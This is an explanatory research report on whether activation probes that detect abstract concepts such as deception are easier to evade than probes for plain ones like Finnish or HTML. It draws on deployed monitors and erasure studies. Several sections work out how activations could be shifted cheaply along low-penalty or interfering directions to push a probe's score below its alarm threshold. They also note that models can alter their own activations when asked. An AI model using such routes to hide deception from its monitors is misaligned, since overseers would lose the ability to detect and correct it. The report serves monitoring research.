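# Are monitors that read abstract internal concepts easier to evade than those that read low-level ones?

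## What activation monitors read and what makes a concept abstract

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model. It reads numbers that the model computes internally while processing text and raises an alarm when they fit a pattern its builders associate with some concept. The concept can be as plain as "this text is in Finnish" or as contested as "this reply is deceptive". Such monitors are one way to improve monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines this as how well people can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is behaving as its makers intended. The model's internal numbers are part of that other evidence, and they may contain information that its written answers leave out.

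It is unclear whether a monitor that detects deception is easier to evade than one that detects Finnish. There are decent arguments both ways, and they depend on what makes one concept more abstract than another, which is not entirely clear either.

### From text to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds to its numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes one step of this addition, in which a neuron multiplies a fixed vector by how strongly it fires and adds the result to the stream. Other parts of the layer, called attention heads, bring in information from earlier tokens, so each token's list also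 reflects the text before it.

The values in the stream at a given layer and token are the activations that most monitors read. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out, these vectors carry rich information about the model's computations, but a person looking at the raw numbers can make nothing of them. A probe gets round this for one concept at a time. The simplest kind, the linear probe, computes

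score = w · h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the result up or down. The dot product w · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Geometrically, w picks out a direction in the space of activations, the concept direction, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

Builders usually train w and b. They label a collection of texts, run the model over them, and adjust w and b until the texts with the concept score high and the others low. Another method needs no labelled texts. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) ran each model on "Tell me about" followed by a concept such as bread, took the residual stream at the last token, and subtracted the average for a set of unrelated words. They used the result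 as the concept direction.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let w = (1, −2, 0.5) and b = −1, and take a text of four tokens:

| Token | h | w · h + b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 − 2 + 0 − 1 = −2 |
| 2 | (2, 0, 2) | 2 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 2 |
| 3 | (4, −1, 2) | 4 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 6 |
| 4 | (0, 0, −2) | 0 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 |

The monitor has to combine these four scores into one. It could use their mean, which is 1, or their maximum, which is 6. A compromise is the exponential moving average, in which each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous average. Starting from zero, the average takes the values −1, 0.5, 3.25 and 0.625, with a peak of 3.25. If the alarm goes off above 3, the maximum and the moving average trigger it, but the mean does not.

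The choice matters more as texts get longer. If the same four tokens appear in a document whose other 96 tokens each score −2, the mean drops to −1.88 while the maximum stays at 6, so averaging dilutes a short harmful passage. Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely, because a long harmless text has more tokens that might spike. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) deals with spikes by averaging scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and using a moving average once the probe is running. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) settles on a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

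The alarm level is called the threshold. Raising it produces fewer false positives (alarms on harmless text) and more false negatives (misses). Developers of widely used products care a lot about false positives because nearly all their traffic is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, compared their classifiers at thresholds where each classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

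Two measures of a monitor's quality recur in this literature, and a monitor can do well on one and badly on the other. AUROC is the chance that a random true case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of true cases the monitor catches when the threshold lets one harmless case in a hundred raise an alarm. Suppose 100 true cases all score 3, 95 harmless cases score 0, and five harmless cases score 4. A random true case outscores a random harmless one 95% of the time, so AUROC is 0.95. But keeping false alarms to one in a hundred requires a threshold high enough to exclude the harmless cases at 4, which also excludes every true case, so recall is zero. Recall at a low false positive rate is more informative for a monitor meant to be deployed.

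### Who uses them in 2026

Three of the largest developers have deployed activation monitors. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues built a system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned language model. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The probe is appealing largely because it needs little extra computation. It reads activations that the protected model computes anyway, so it adds a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token, by the team's estimate, while even a small separate language model would add about eight billion.

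Google DeepMind's probes, which Kramár and colleagues developed on Gemini 2.5 Flash, are designed to detect attempts to get help with cyberattacks. They read a single middle layer and only the user's input, whereas Anthropic's probe reads all layers and the answer as well. Google DeepMind has deployed probes of this kind in its public Gemini models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers on two models, Sol and Terra. When the classifiers find a pattern suggesting that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to decide whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then makes the finer judgement. OpenAI's stack therefore has monitors at two levels of abstraction. Its published recall figures (94.8% for biology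 and 80.6% for cybersecurity, on deliberately hard test sets) cover the whole chain, so they don't show which level fails more often.

All three deployments target topics and harmful requests. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that the Anthropic and Google systems address misuse by people, not the worry that a model might learn to evade a probe during training. That worry is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes monitors that inspect activations more urgent. When a model writes out less of its reasoning, its overseers have more reason to want to read concepts such as deception directly from its activations.

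### Four senses of "abstract"

People tend to agree that deception is more abstract than capital letters. They may have quite different reasons in mind.

One reason is that capital letters can be identified from the text alone, while harmfulness can depend on context. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model got all of them right. When the researchers repeated the questions with a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. That context was in the prompt, but sometimes the relevant context is missing from the text. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as a test domain partly because harmful requests there look so much like ordinary defensive work, and OpenAI gives verified security professionals some help that it withholds from everyone else. The same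 request can therefore count as harmful or harmless depending on who sent it.

This limits activation monitors as much as any reader of text. A model computes its activations from the text and its own weights, so if neither contains the sender's purpose, no probe can recover it. But when the model itself is deceptive, the missing fact is about the model, and its activations might well contain that fact even when the text does not.

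A second sense of "abstract" concerns depth, or how many layers the model needs before a probe can read the concept. Whether a token is in capitals is a fact about that token, so a probe could probably read it at the first layer. A comforting tone develops over a whole passage, so the model has to combine many tokens before a probe can detect it. Depth seems measurable, but it is an imperfect guide to abstractness. Kowalski and colleagues found that when models are told to strengthen a concept's signal, they do so mostly in the deeper half of the network, and the concepts included a concrete one, bread.

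A concept can also be abstract because it is broad, meaning that it covers very different cases. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a scheme from the study of animal behaviour to show how much the word "deception" covers. A stick insect deceives by its shape alone. An opossum plays dead by reflex, and a model that has learned in training to give wrong answers to any user named Alice may be doing something similar. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Smith and colleagues doubt that these cases necessarily have much in common internally, and they warn that a detector that works perfectly on bluffing might miss reflexive deception.

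Finally, a concept may depend on the model's beliefs or aims. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome". On this definition, a model that says something false is deceiving only if it knows better and wants the listener to be wrong. A model told to play a liar may not intend to mislead anyone, and Smith and colleagues think it unclear whether that should count as deception.

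The table places seven concepts on each scale. The column on layers is an informed guess and would vary from model to model.

| Concept | Does the text settle it? | Where it becomes readable | How varied the cases are | Does it depend on the model's beliefs or aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Yes | First layers | Very alike | No |
| HTML | Yes | Early | Alike, with the same tags throughout | No |
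| Finnish | Yes | Early | Any subject, but common words and endings | No |
| Chemistry | Mostly | Early to middle | Fairly varied | No |
| Comforting tone | Mostly, given the whole passage | Middle | Varied | No |
| Harmfulness | Often not | Middle or later | Very varied | Hardly; the user's purpose matters more |
| Deception | No | Later, if any one layer suffices | Very varied | Yes |

Capital letters and deception sit at opposite ends of every column, which may be why the differences between the columns are easy to overlook. The concepts in between show those differences. A comforting tone takes many forms and some depth to compute, yet a careful reader can usually recognize it from the text alone. Harmfulness often can't be judged from the text alone, but it has little to do with the model's goals. Finnish text includes recipes, contracts and love letters, but it is still easy to spot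 because they share a vocabulary. Even a case of deception can rank high in some columns and low in others. The model that misleads Alice, for example, responds to a narrow cue that anyone can see in the text.

Comparing a probe for HTML with a probe for harmfulness changes at least three of these properties at once, so if the harmfulness probe does worse, the result does not show which property was responsible.

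### Evasion and ordinary misses

A monitor can fail without anyone trying to defeat it, and this report calls that an ordinary miss. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, because the long prompts differed from the training data. In evasion, the behaviour continues, but an attack, training, or the model's own control over its activations pushes the monitor's score below its threshold.

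The two failures may need different fixes. New ways of pooling scores and more varied training data improved the Gemini probes on long inputs, but Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The distinction also affects comparisons between monitors. For example, a deception monitor might catch 60% of cases in ordinary use and 55% under attack, while an HTML monitor catches 99% in ordinary use and 70% under the same attack. The attack lowers the deception monitor's recall by 5 percentage points and the HTML monitor's by 29. Someone who saw only the results under attack would wrongly conclude that the abstract concept was easier to evade, when it was just harder to detect even without an attack.

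A score can fall below the threshold in three ways. In the most familiar, someone rewords or disguises a request, and the model computes different activations from the new words. Context helps defenders against this. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks on prompts and answers with a single classifier that saw the whole exchange, hired testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt. (The counts were thirteen and two, so the ratio is rough, and the classifiers were language models, not probes.) Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse, which makes the attack less useful. Under two attacks that the team examined, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

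The activations can also change while the text stays the same. Kowalski and colleagues found that many current models can, to some degree, change their activations in this way when asked. In simple tasks, they can do it well enough to sometimes evade several kinds of monitor.

In the remaining route, the monitor may be working correctly. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt that seems to make a model lie sometimes appears to change what the model believes instead. The model then says something false that it believes is true. A deception monitor should give such a statement a low score, so the people relying on the monitor get no warning that the statement is false.

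This third route is hardly available for low-level concepts, because a Finnish text remains Finnish whatever a model believes. Harmfulness is an intermediate case, since a false story about the user's purpose may change how the model represents a request without changing what the user will do with the answer. So abstraction, in the sense of depending on beliefs and aims, seems to create an extra way for a monitor to fail. It is much less clear whether it makes the other two routes easier or harder.

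### Two opposed expectations

One argument for expecting monitors of abstract concepts to be easier to evade is that these concepts are broad. There are many ways to be deceptive or harmful, and a builder's labelled examples will cover only some of them. Training finds a direction that those examples share, but new kinds of cases may not score highly on it. The direction may also depend heavily on wording that happened to accompany the concept in the examples. An attacker, or a training process that rewards low scores, can then search through many alternatives and needs only one that the probe does not cover. HTML offers no such alternatives, because a page without tags is no longer HTML. On this view, the warning from Smith and colleagues about bluffs and reflexes is a warning about breadth.

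Abstract concepts might instead be hard to hide, because a model uses them in many places. If judging a request harmful affects whether the model answers, what it leaves out and how it phrases the rest, then traces of that judgement should appear at many tokens and layers, and removing them all should interfere with the model's work on the task. Some evidence suggests that the signal is spread out. Cunningham and colleagues got their best results from a probe that read every layer, with attacks succeeding about 1.4% of the time, and results worsened as they used fewer layers. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as one would expect if no one neuron carried the whole concept. Goel and colleagues, however, brought Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on the questions with a harmful purpose back up to 93% by turning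 down a single internal feature linked to refusal, so at least one effect of recognising harm depends heavily on a single feature. That experiment changed how the model responded to harm but may have left its representation of harm intact. None of these studies ran the same test on a plain concept such as HTML, whose signal might be spread just as widely.

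## The geometry of hiding a concept from a probe

Both expectations are partly claims about geometry, one about how many directions a concept occupies and the other about how much damage is done by lowering the concept's signal. For linear probes, we can work out what each claim would require, and a few experiments give rough values for the quantities involved.

### How far an activation has to move

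Suppose the builder folds the threshold into b, so that the alarm goes off whenever w · h + b is above zero. The points where the score is exactly zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The shortest route from h to the boundary runs straight against w. Each unit of distance along that route lowers the score by ||w||, the length of w, so the distance to the boundary is

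margin = |w · h + b| / ||w||

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The length of w is 5, so the margin is 20/5 = 4. Moving h 4 units in the direction opposite to w brings it to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. Multiplying w and b by ten would multiply the score by ten but leave the margin at 4, so margins allow a fairer comparison between probes than raw scores do. Comparing margins across layers still needs some care, because a distance of 4 means less where activations are typically large.

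Theory gives some reason to expect smaller margins for concepts that the text leaves uncertain. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) treat text as the product of hidden concepts. They prove that if a network has learned to predict the next token well, its final activations are approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of those concepts given the text. This approximation requires several technical conditions, chiefly that the text nearly determines the concepts. Where it holds, a suitable probe measures something like the log-odds that a concept is present. A text that is Finnish with probability 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9, while a request that is harmful with probability 90% has log-odds of 2.2. If one unit of log-odds moved the activations equally far in both cases, the Finnish text would have about three times the margin.

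That last step goes beyond what Liu and colleagues prove, and it depends on a condition that may well not hold. Their guarantee is weakest for concepts that the text does not determine. It also covers only the final layer, whereas many monitors read middle layers. A small margin would cause ordinary misses as well as evasion, so it would not by itself show that anyone had found the concept easy to hide.

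### When several probes can raise the alarm

Now suppose a monitor has k probes on directions at right angles to one another, and any one of them can raise the alarm. An activation that lies a distance m above every boundary has to move by at least m against each of the k directions. Since the directions are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the combined shift:

√(m² + m² + … + m²) = m√k

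No shorter shift works, because the squared length of any shift is at least the sum of its squared movements along the k directions. With a margin of 4, silencing one probe takes a shift of 4, silencing four takes a shift of 8, and silencing 25 takes a shift of 20, so using 25 probes instead of one multiplies the distance by only five. The gain is smaller if the probes overlap. For two unit-length directions whose dot product is c, silencing both probes takes a shift of m√(2/(1 + c)), which is just 5% more than m when c is 0.8.

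The formula also assumes that every harmful case scores high on all k probes. The two expectations about abstract concepts seem to differ on this point. In a simple example, harmless texts' scores on each probe follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the probes' errors are independent. A harmful text scores 4 on any probe where its signal appears. To keep the total false alarm rate at 1%, a monitor with ten probes can allow each probe a rate of only about 0.1%, which requires a higher threshold than a single probe would need.

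| Monitor | Threshold | Margin on each probe that fires | Shortest shift that silences all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 2.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Ten probes, signal in all ten | 3.09 | 0.91 | 2.88 |
| Ten probes, signal in only one | 3.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If the model represents a concept redundantly, so that every case appears in all ten directions, the additional probes help a lot. If each direction instead corresponds to a different kind of case, using all ten probes makes each kind easier to hide than it would be from a single probe dedicated to it. The additional probes may still be worth having, because the dedicated probe would miss the other nine kinds. "Deception has many directions" could describe either situation, though the two have opposite implications for evasion.

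### Why distance is not cost

Someone who wants to evade a monitor probably cares less about how far the activations have to move than about how much the move impairs the model. Hiding a model's deception is useless if it scrambles the activations so much that the model can no longer deceive anyone.

If the model already does its task about as well as it can, a small shift δ in the activations raises its task loss by approximately ½δᵀHδ, where H is a matrix describing how steeply the loss rises in each direction. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) uses the same kind of expression as a local approximation to measures of how much an edit changes a set of activations.

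Lowering the reading of a unit-length probe w by m means choosing δ so that w · δ = −m. To find the cheapest such shift, minimise ½δᵀHδ under that constraint. The condition for a minimum is Hδ = λw for some number λ, so δ = λH⁻¹w. The constraint then gives λ = −m / (wᵀH⁻¹w), and substituting back gives

minimum cost = m² / (2wᵀH⁻¹w)

For example, suppose activations have two entries, the margin is m = 1, and H = diag(10, 0.1), so that moving along the first axis incurs a hundred times the penalty of moving equally far along the second. A probe along the first axis, w = (1, 0), has wᵀH⁻¹w = 0.1, so silencing it incurs a penalty of at least 1/0.2 = 5. For w = (0.8, 0.6), wᵀH⁻¹w = 0.064 + 3.6 = 3.664, and the minimum penalty is about 0.14, roughly 37 times smaller for the same margin.

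The shift that achieves this, roughly (−0.02, −1.64), disrupts the task least. It is 64% longer than the shortest shift, which goes straight against w = (0.8, 0.6) and has a task penalty of 3.2, but it runs almost entirely along the second axis, where movement hardly affects the task.

This weakens the argument that a concept is hard to hide because the model uses it. The argument requires that moving activations along any direction that overlaps appreciably with the probe harms the model's performance, not only moving them directly against the concept direction. With thousands of dimensions available, a single direction that does little harm can be enough to evade the probe. The model may well use an abstract concept in more ways than a low-level one, but the probe for the abstract concept could still rely partly on a direction that the task does not need.

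Adding a probe can block a low-penalty way to evade detection. Suppose a second probe, (0.6, −0.8), is added at right angles to w = (0.8, 0.6), also with a margin of 1. Silencing the new probe alone carries a penalty of only 0.08. But movement along the low-penalty axis can't silence both probes, because one requires a decrease and the other an increase. Silencing both requires a movement of 1.4 along the high-penalty axis, which carries a penalty of 9.8, even though the total distance rises only from 1 to 1.41. In a real model, many other low-penalty directions would probably remain, and a second probe would seldom raise the penalty this much.

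Retraining the probe on cases that got past it can have a similar effect. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on the usual training losses exactly when the classes have the same average activation. Defeating every linear probe in this sense therefore requires moving the average harmful activation onto the average harmless one, with no choice of direction. If the two averages in the example differ by (0.8, 0.6), the penalty is at least 3.2 instead of 0.14. Even that might not defeat a monitor, because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, a linear score can still be useful for ranking cases when the averages are equal. If every harmless case scores 0 while 90% of harmful cases score 1 and the rest score −9, the averages are equal and a threshold of 0.5 still catches 90% of the harmful cases.

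This argument is an illustration and depends on strong assumptions. The shifts must be small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. H must be positive definite, so that a shift in any direction carries a penalty. If some direction carries no penalty and the probe overlaps with it, the evader can hide the concept without penalty. The derivation also assumes the evader can move the activations at one layer in any way, which is impossible for someone who can only reword a prompt. H also differs for every text and task, and it has nearly 17 million entries for a model whose activations have 4,096.

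### What erasing a concept has cost in practice

Researchers can also estimate, more crudely, how much hiding a concept would harm a model by removing the concept from its activations and measuring how much worse it performs. Most of this work began with grammar. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the activations, then removed the directions it used. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how often BERT still predicted the right word.

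Removing coarse part of speech (12 labels, such as noun and verb) lowered the model's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so the grammatical information seemed to matter. A linear probe detected the beginnings and ends of phrases with 83–85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage from removal. A monitor could therefore work well on ordinary cases while reading a signal that the model doesn't go on to use, and such a signal would presumably be easy to hide.

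The size of these losses in accuracy depended heavily on the method. In BERT's 768-dimensional space, the repeated removals took out 264 directions for coarse part of speech and 738 for grammatical relations. Belrose and colleagues' eraser, LEACE, removes only as many directions as it needs to give the classes equal averages, and it changes the activations as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with LEACE. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each removal; it was 94.1% before.

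| Property | Repeated removal (2020) | Equally many random directions | LEACE (2025) | Equally many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 7.1% | 12.3% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 12.3% | 56.5% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 61.9% | 89.7% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Erasing coarse part of speech reduced performance by 32 percentage points with the older method but only 4 with LEACE. Most of the original damage was probably collateral, though the older method may also have removed traces of grammar that LEACE leaves in place, since LEACE only guarantees protection against linear classifiers. Newer methods may reduce the damage further. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, which gives the same linear protection while preserving the relationship between the activations and the task. Any measured drop in performance therefore seems best read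 as an upper limit on what a clever evader would lose by getting past linear probes.

Removing a concept harms a model's predictions much more when the removal covers every layer. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech throughout several larger models and measured prediction loss in bits per byte of text. For LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while random removals had no visible effect. A predictor that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.90. The loss of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 0.64 to 3.57, worse than the frequency-only predictor for its data (2.66). By contrast, applying the same eraser at single layers of BERT had only mild effects up to layer 8. This suggests that evading a monitor that reads all layers, like Anthropic's, may harm a model's predictions considerably more than evading one that reads a single layer. However,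 these experiments erased a grammatical concept, so they don't show whether the same holds for abstract ones.

Comparable figures for abstract concepts are scarce, and none of those discussed below comes from a clean comparison. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closest to a matched pair, using LEACE to remove negation and sentiment from BERT. Negation is close to a surface feature of the text, and sentiment is somewhat more abstract. The paper measures how far pairs of minimally different sentences collapse towards each other after the removal. The collapse was 0.030 for negation and 0.032 for sentiment at layer 6, and 0.099 and 0.068 at layer 11. By this measure, sentiment was no more deeply embedded than negation, although the measure captures changes in distance between sentences rather than loss of task performance.

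In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) removed a direction for refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests, from seven chat models. They then measured performance on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Scores fell by an average of 5.6 points when the direction was found by comparing average activations, and by 3.1 points when it was chosen partly to limit side effects. Removing different directions for the same concept therefore lowered scores by quite different amounts, as one would expect from the quadratic example. The 5.6-point loss on TruthfulQA can't be compared with the 4-point loss in BERT's word prediction, because the models and tasks differ and the refusal figures have no baseline from random removals.

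The evidence is weaker for deception. In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) repeatedly removed deception-related features from DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model, and retrained it on false statements after each removal. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once. The model kept regaining the ability to produce falsehoods. Over ten cycles its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko takes this as a sign that deception is entangled with general language ability. But most of the increase came during the retraining, and no control run removed random features instead, so the rise may have had little to do with deception.

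How much hiding a concept harms a model's performance also depends on what the model is doing. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), erasing syntax only slightly worsened word-by-word translation, which doesn't need syntax. Removing part-of-speech information from BERT cut its accuracy on masked conjunctions by 74 points and on masked nouns by 9. Similarly, a model that has to keep track of what its listener believes would presumably perform worse if it lost its representation of the deception, whereas one that gives wrong answers automatically might not. Hiding the same abstract concept could therefore harm performance a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others.

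### One direction or many

The √k result depends on how many directions a concept occupies, but researchers count directions in different ways, and some of these counts are not relevant to evasion.

Truth is the best-studied case. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) investigated why probes trained on plain statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" fail on statements containing "not". They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional space. One direction, G, tracks truth in general, while the other, P, tracks truth but reverses when the statement is negated. If the two are perpendicular with lengths g and p, a probe trained only on plain statements points along G + P. It separates true from false in proportion to g² + p² for plain statements and g² − p² for negated ones, so it gets negated statements backwards when p is larger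 than g. According to Bürger's summary of the paper, a classifier that accounts for both directions identified 95% of lies in a set of more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe.

The finding of two directions may be specific to one layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed both directions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, P accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues analysed, each accounts for about 33%. After that, G dominates and P fades. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing. Other evidence suggests that a second dimension doesn't always disappear. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the directions for "true"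 and "false" were not exact opposites and together had an effective dimension of 1.7 to 1.9.

Researchers can also count a concept's directions by intervening on them. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for cones, meaning sets of directions formed by adding up a few perpendicular ones with non-negative weights, in which every direction influences refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, did the same for simple true and false statements. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, removing a random direction from a five-dimensional cone flipped at least 97% of answers. In Gemma-2-2B, this flipped 100% of answers for a two-dimensional cone but only 27% for a five-dimensional one, so smaller models may have room for fewer directions. Yu and colleagues did not try cones with more than five dimensions.

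These results don't justify setting k = 5 in m√k. Removing any one direction changes the behaviour, so the others are not acting as backups. The cones show that there are many places to interfere with truth or refusal, but not that a probe could read the same concept independently in five places. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions need not be independent: removing one weakened the expression of the other in later layers. They searched for directions that do not affect each other in this way and found several for refusal, which is better evidence of redundancy. *Value Entanglement* (2026) hints at something similar for morality, since removing a single morality direction had no reliable effect on the models' moral ratings. The paper's tentative explanation is that models might represent morality redundantly, or just strongly.

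*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 models and found that telling correct answers from incorrect ones worked best with two to eight dimensions and got worse with more. Within those dimensions, correct and incorrect answers each formed a single cluster, and comparing an answer's distance to the two cluster centres worked about as well as a trained probe. So within one dataset, this abstract property was close to a single shift in the average activation. That did not hold across datasets. A probe trained on one dataset scored 0.39 to 0.66 AUROC on others, which is near guessing. Training on several datasets together raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 on instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Finding few dimensions in a narrow dataset is therefore weak evidence of how many directions a monitor has to cover.

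Deception seems to follow the same pattern. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier papers for the idea that models represent forms of deception differently or along many directions at once. In one of them, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with instructions describing particular types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and tested them on ten datasets. A generic probe averaged 0.689 AUROC, and the best single probe they could select in advance averaged 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, a figure inflated by that selection. Still, on a set of lies told under pressure, the generic probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on pressured dishonesty scored 0.697.

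These experiments suggest that deception is closer to the bottom row of the table of ten probes than to the middle one, although they don't count directions and the types of deception are not fully separate. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) summarises the same work as showing that some forms overlap heavily. Different cases appear in different directions, so a builder who adds directions covers more cases but perhaps doesn't make the probe much harder to evade. This is evidence that breadth makes abstract concepts easier to hide, though nobody in these studies was trying to hide a concept from a probe. Counts for HTML or capital letters made by the same methods would also help.

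### Do disturbances grow with depth?

Abstract concepts may also be more exposed because a small change to the input may grow as it passes through the layers. An attacker's change would then have more layers in which to grow before reaching a concept that becomes readable only in a late layer than before reaching one readable at the start.

A concept read at a deeper layer is easier to hide from a probe only if disturbances grow along the concept direction faster than the concept's own signal does. If each layer multiplies a disturbance by 1.1, the disturbance is 1.6 times its original size after five layers and nearly 11 times after 25. But the layers also change the margin it has to cross. If they push texts with and without the concept apart by the same factor of 1.1, the disturbance covers the same fraction of the margin at every layer. If they push them apart by 1.15 per layer, a disturbance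 that could cross the whole margin at layer 5 would cover only about 41% of it at layer 25. The disturbance's direction also matters, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a disturbance in a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given probe.

By contrast, truth probes from deeper layers depended less on wording for at least one small edit, adding "not" to a sentence. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities. Those from layers 4 to 10 scored close to zero AUROC on negated statements, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones, while those from middle layers handled negated statements well. The late-layer probes for these simple facts also resembled one another more than the early ones did, which suggests that the model's representation was more stable in late layers.

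When the model had to count how many of five cities were in a given country, or work out an equation, the truth of the statement became readable only in much later layers, and the directions converged less clearly across layers. Probes also transferred worse as the number of reasoning steps increased. If an abstract concept such as deception requires several such steps, its signal might appear late and be less reliable because of the extra computation, rather than because small disturbances grow.

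Elazar and colleagues also found hints that layers can repair damage. When they erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, later layers recovered most of it, and probes on those later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. After erasures in the second half of the network, the loss was 17 to 46 points. With the target word masked, however, the pattern reversed, and later layers never recovered from an erasure at layer 2. A plausible explanation is that the model can rebuild a property as long as the information it came from is still available. An abstract concept that an evader suppresses at an early layer might therefore reappear at a later one if the rest of the text still implies it. All of this evidence comes from erasures or changes of wording, so it bears only indirectly on how a deliberate attack would grow.

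### Concepts that share directions

Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which they can do by giving features overlapping directions, called superposition. Superposition could make a monitor fragile, because unrelated features can lower its reading.

One way a model can easily evade a probe is for other features to lower the probe's reading. Suppose a concept has strength 4 along its own direction, and the alarm goes off above 3. Three unrelated features, also of strength 4, each have a direction whose dot product with the concept's is −0.1. Each lowers the reading by 0.4, so the total falls to 2.8 and the alarm doesn't go off. The concept is still as strong as before, and the model can still use it.

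Training can partly protect a probe from interfering features. With a single interfering feature, training can make the probe perpendicular to it, which loses only about half a percent of the concept's signal. With thousands, the probe can't be perpendicular to all of them, and it will mostly compensate for those that appeared in its training data. Unusual content might then combine features that the builder never saw together.

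If a concept shares its directions with features that the task needs, crude attempts to suppress it can harm those features too. This may be part of what Kapelko observed in DistilGPT-2, and it is clearer in the work on part of speech. An older eraser that ignores correlations between features raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24 bits per byte, while LEACE raised it to 1.73, so about 60% of the older method's damage was avoidable. A careful evader would avoid much of it too, so sharing directions protects a concept mainly against clumsy attempts to hide it.

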